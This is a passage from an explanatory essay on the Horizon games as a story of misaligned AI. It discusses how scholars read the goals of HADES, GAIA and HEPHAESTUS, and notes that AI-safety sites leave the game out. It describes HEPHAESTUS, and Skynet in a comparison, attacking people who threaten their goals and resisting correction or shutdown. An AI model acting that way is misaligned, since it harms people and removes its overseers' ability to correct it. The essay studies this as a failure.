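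Burch's fear came closer to reality in May 2025, when Epic Games put an AI-voiced Darth Vader in *Fortnite*. The character used the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous year, and his family had agreed to it. SAG-AFTRA still filed a complaint alleging that Epic's subsidiary had replaced union work without bargaining over it.

The union suspended its strike that June, and its members approved a new contract in July with about 95 per cent of the vote. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers withdraw consent for new material during a strike. That covers much of what Burch had asked for, at least on union productions. The prototype doesn't seem to have appeared in any released game.

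### Who has read it as a story about bad goals?

Nobody in these arguments asked whether the machines had been given the wrong goals. Some scholars have come close, mostly when writing about HADES.

Faith finds it hard to call HADES evil because "it is doing exactly what it was programmed to do", which sounds like he is blaming a badly specified goal. But HADES was no longer doing the job its designers gave it, because the biosphere of 3020 hadn't failed. Faith doesn't mention the signal that changed HADES, although GAIA describes it in a recording in the first game. He also attributes the start of the Derangement to HADES, when HEPHAESTUS caused it.

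Schmidt suggests a different kind of error. Tate once joked that HADES was "the ultimate killer app", and Schmidt thinks a young AI with a poor grasp of language might have taken this literally. But HADES had already ended three biospheres and handed control back each time, which suggests it understood its job well.

She also suggests that GAIA became kind because Sobeck talked to it as a thinking being, while Tate's relationship with HADES was clinical, though she admits she is assuming this about Tate. On this reading, character comes from upbringing, but GAIA and HADES also had opposite tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of upbringing and task.

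Schmidt also quotes a record of a counselling session in which Brad Andac, one of Faro's leading roboticists, says, "There were no limits. Oh, God, there were no limits." The quotation is too short to show which limits he means. If he means limits on replication or feeding, this is the best evidence yet that the designers specified the robots' behaviour badly and that the glitch only exposed the mistake. He could equally mean that the company had no limits on what it was willing to build, which would point to negligence.

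*GAIA is a Cyborg?* favours the explanation that a glitch in one robot set off "a series of mutations" throughout the system, which would mean the original goal was not at fault.

HEPHAESTUS is the clearest example in the series of an AI with a misspecified goal, because its task left out the value of human life. Yet scholars seem to have written much less about its goals than about GAIA, Aloy or the ethics of hunting its machines. The most detailed discussion of its goals is on fan sites such as TV Tropes.

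People who work on AI safety don't seem to have analysed the story. AISafety.info, a website that introduces the subject to newcomers, has an article on stories that illustrate misaligned AI, including King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The article lists no video games, so Horizon's absence is little evidence of what the compilers would think of it. One commenter on an alignment forum mentions in passing having just finished the sequel, and calls it excellent but without particularly new ideas.

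Horizon would have been a reasonable choice for the list. According to AISafety.info, many people in the field dislike *The Terminator* as an illustration because audiences see its AI, Skynet, as malicious rather than indifferent. The film's defenders reply that Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals, and fights back when they try to switch it off. HEPHAESTUS also attacks people who threaten its goals and resists correction, and neither behavior requires it to hate humanity.

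But Midas is a much easier example to use. One sentence is enough to explain why a man who turns everything he touches to gold will go hungry. To explain HEPHAESTUS, a writer has to introduce GAIA, the nine functions, the missing archive and a signal from another star. By then the reader may reasonably wonder whether the goal or the signal caused the problem.

### Has it changed anyone's mind?

No published study seems to have measured whether playing Horizon changes what people think about AI, autonomous weapons or the environment. The scholars above interpret the game, and some describe their own experience of playing it. Their work can show what a thoughtful player might take from the story, but not how most players respond to it.

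Sales figures don't settle the question either. Millions of people bought the game, but some never finished it, and those who did could skip most of the records that explain the disaster. The reactions to Sony's prototype show that some fans connect the story with real AI, but these fans cared enough to comment and may have disliked AI in games before they heard of Faro.

A proper test would assign people at random to play either Horizon or a similar game without the killer robots, and survey both groups before and after. It would be expensive, since each person would need dozens of hours to reach the relevant scenes. Comparing fans with everyone else would be cheaper but nearly useless, because people who already worry about technology may be more likely to choose the game.

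Even if a study found that the game changed players' beliefs, it wouldn't show that the new beliefs were true. AISafety.info advises readers to treat fictional cases as illustrations, not evidence, partly because some dangerous failures would make dull entertainment.

When the sequel came out in 2022, Sony promised to plant a tree for each American player who unlocked an early trophy, up to 288,000 trees. Players earned the trophy by reaching the game's first valley, which they would do as part of normal play.
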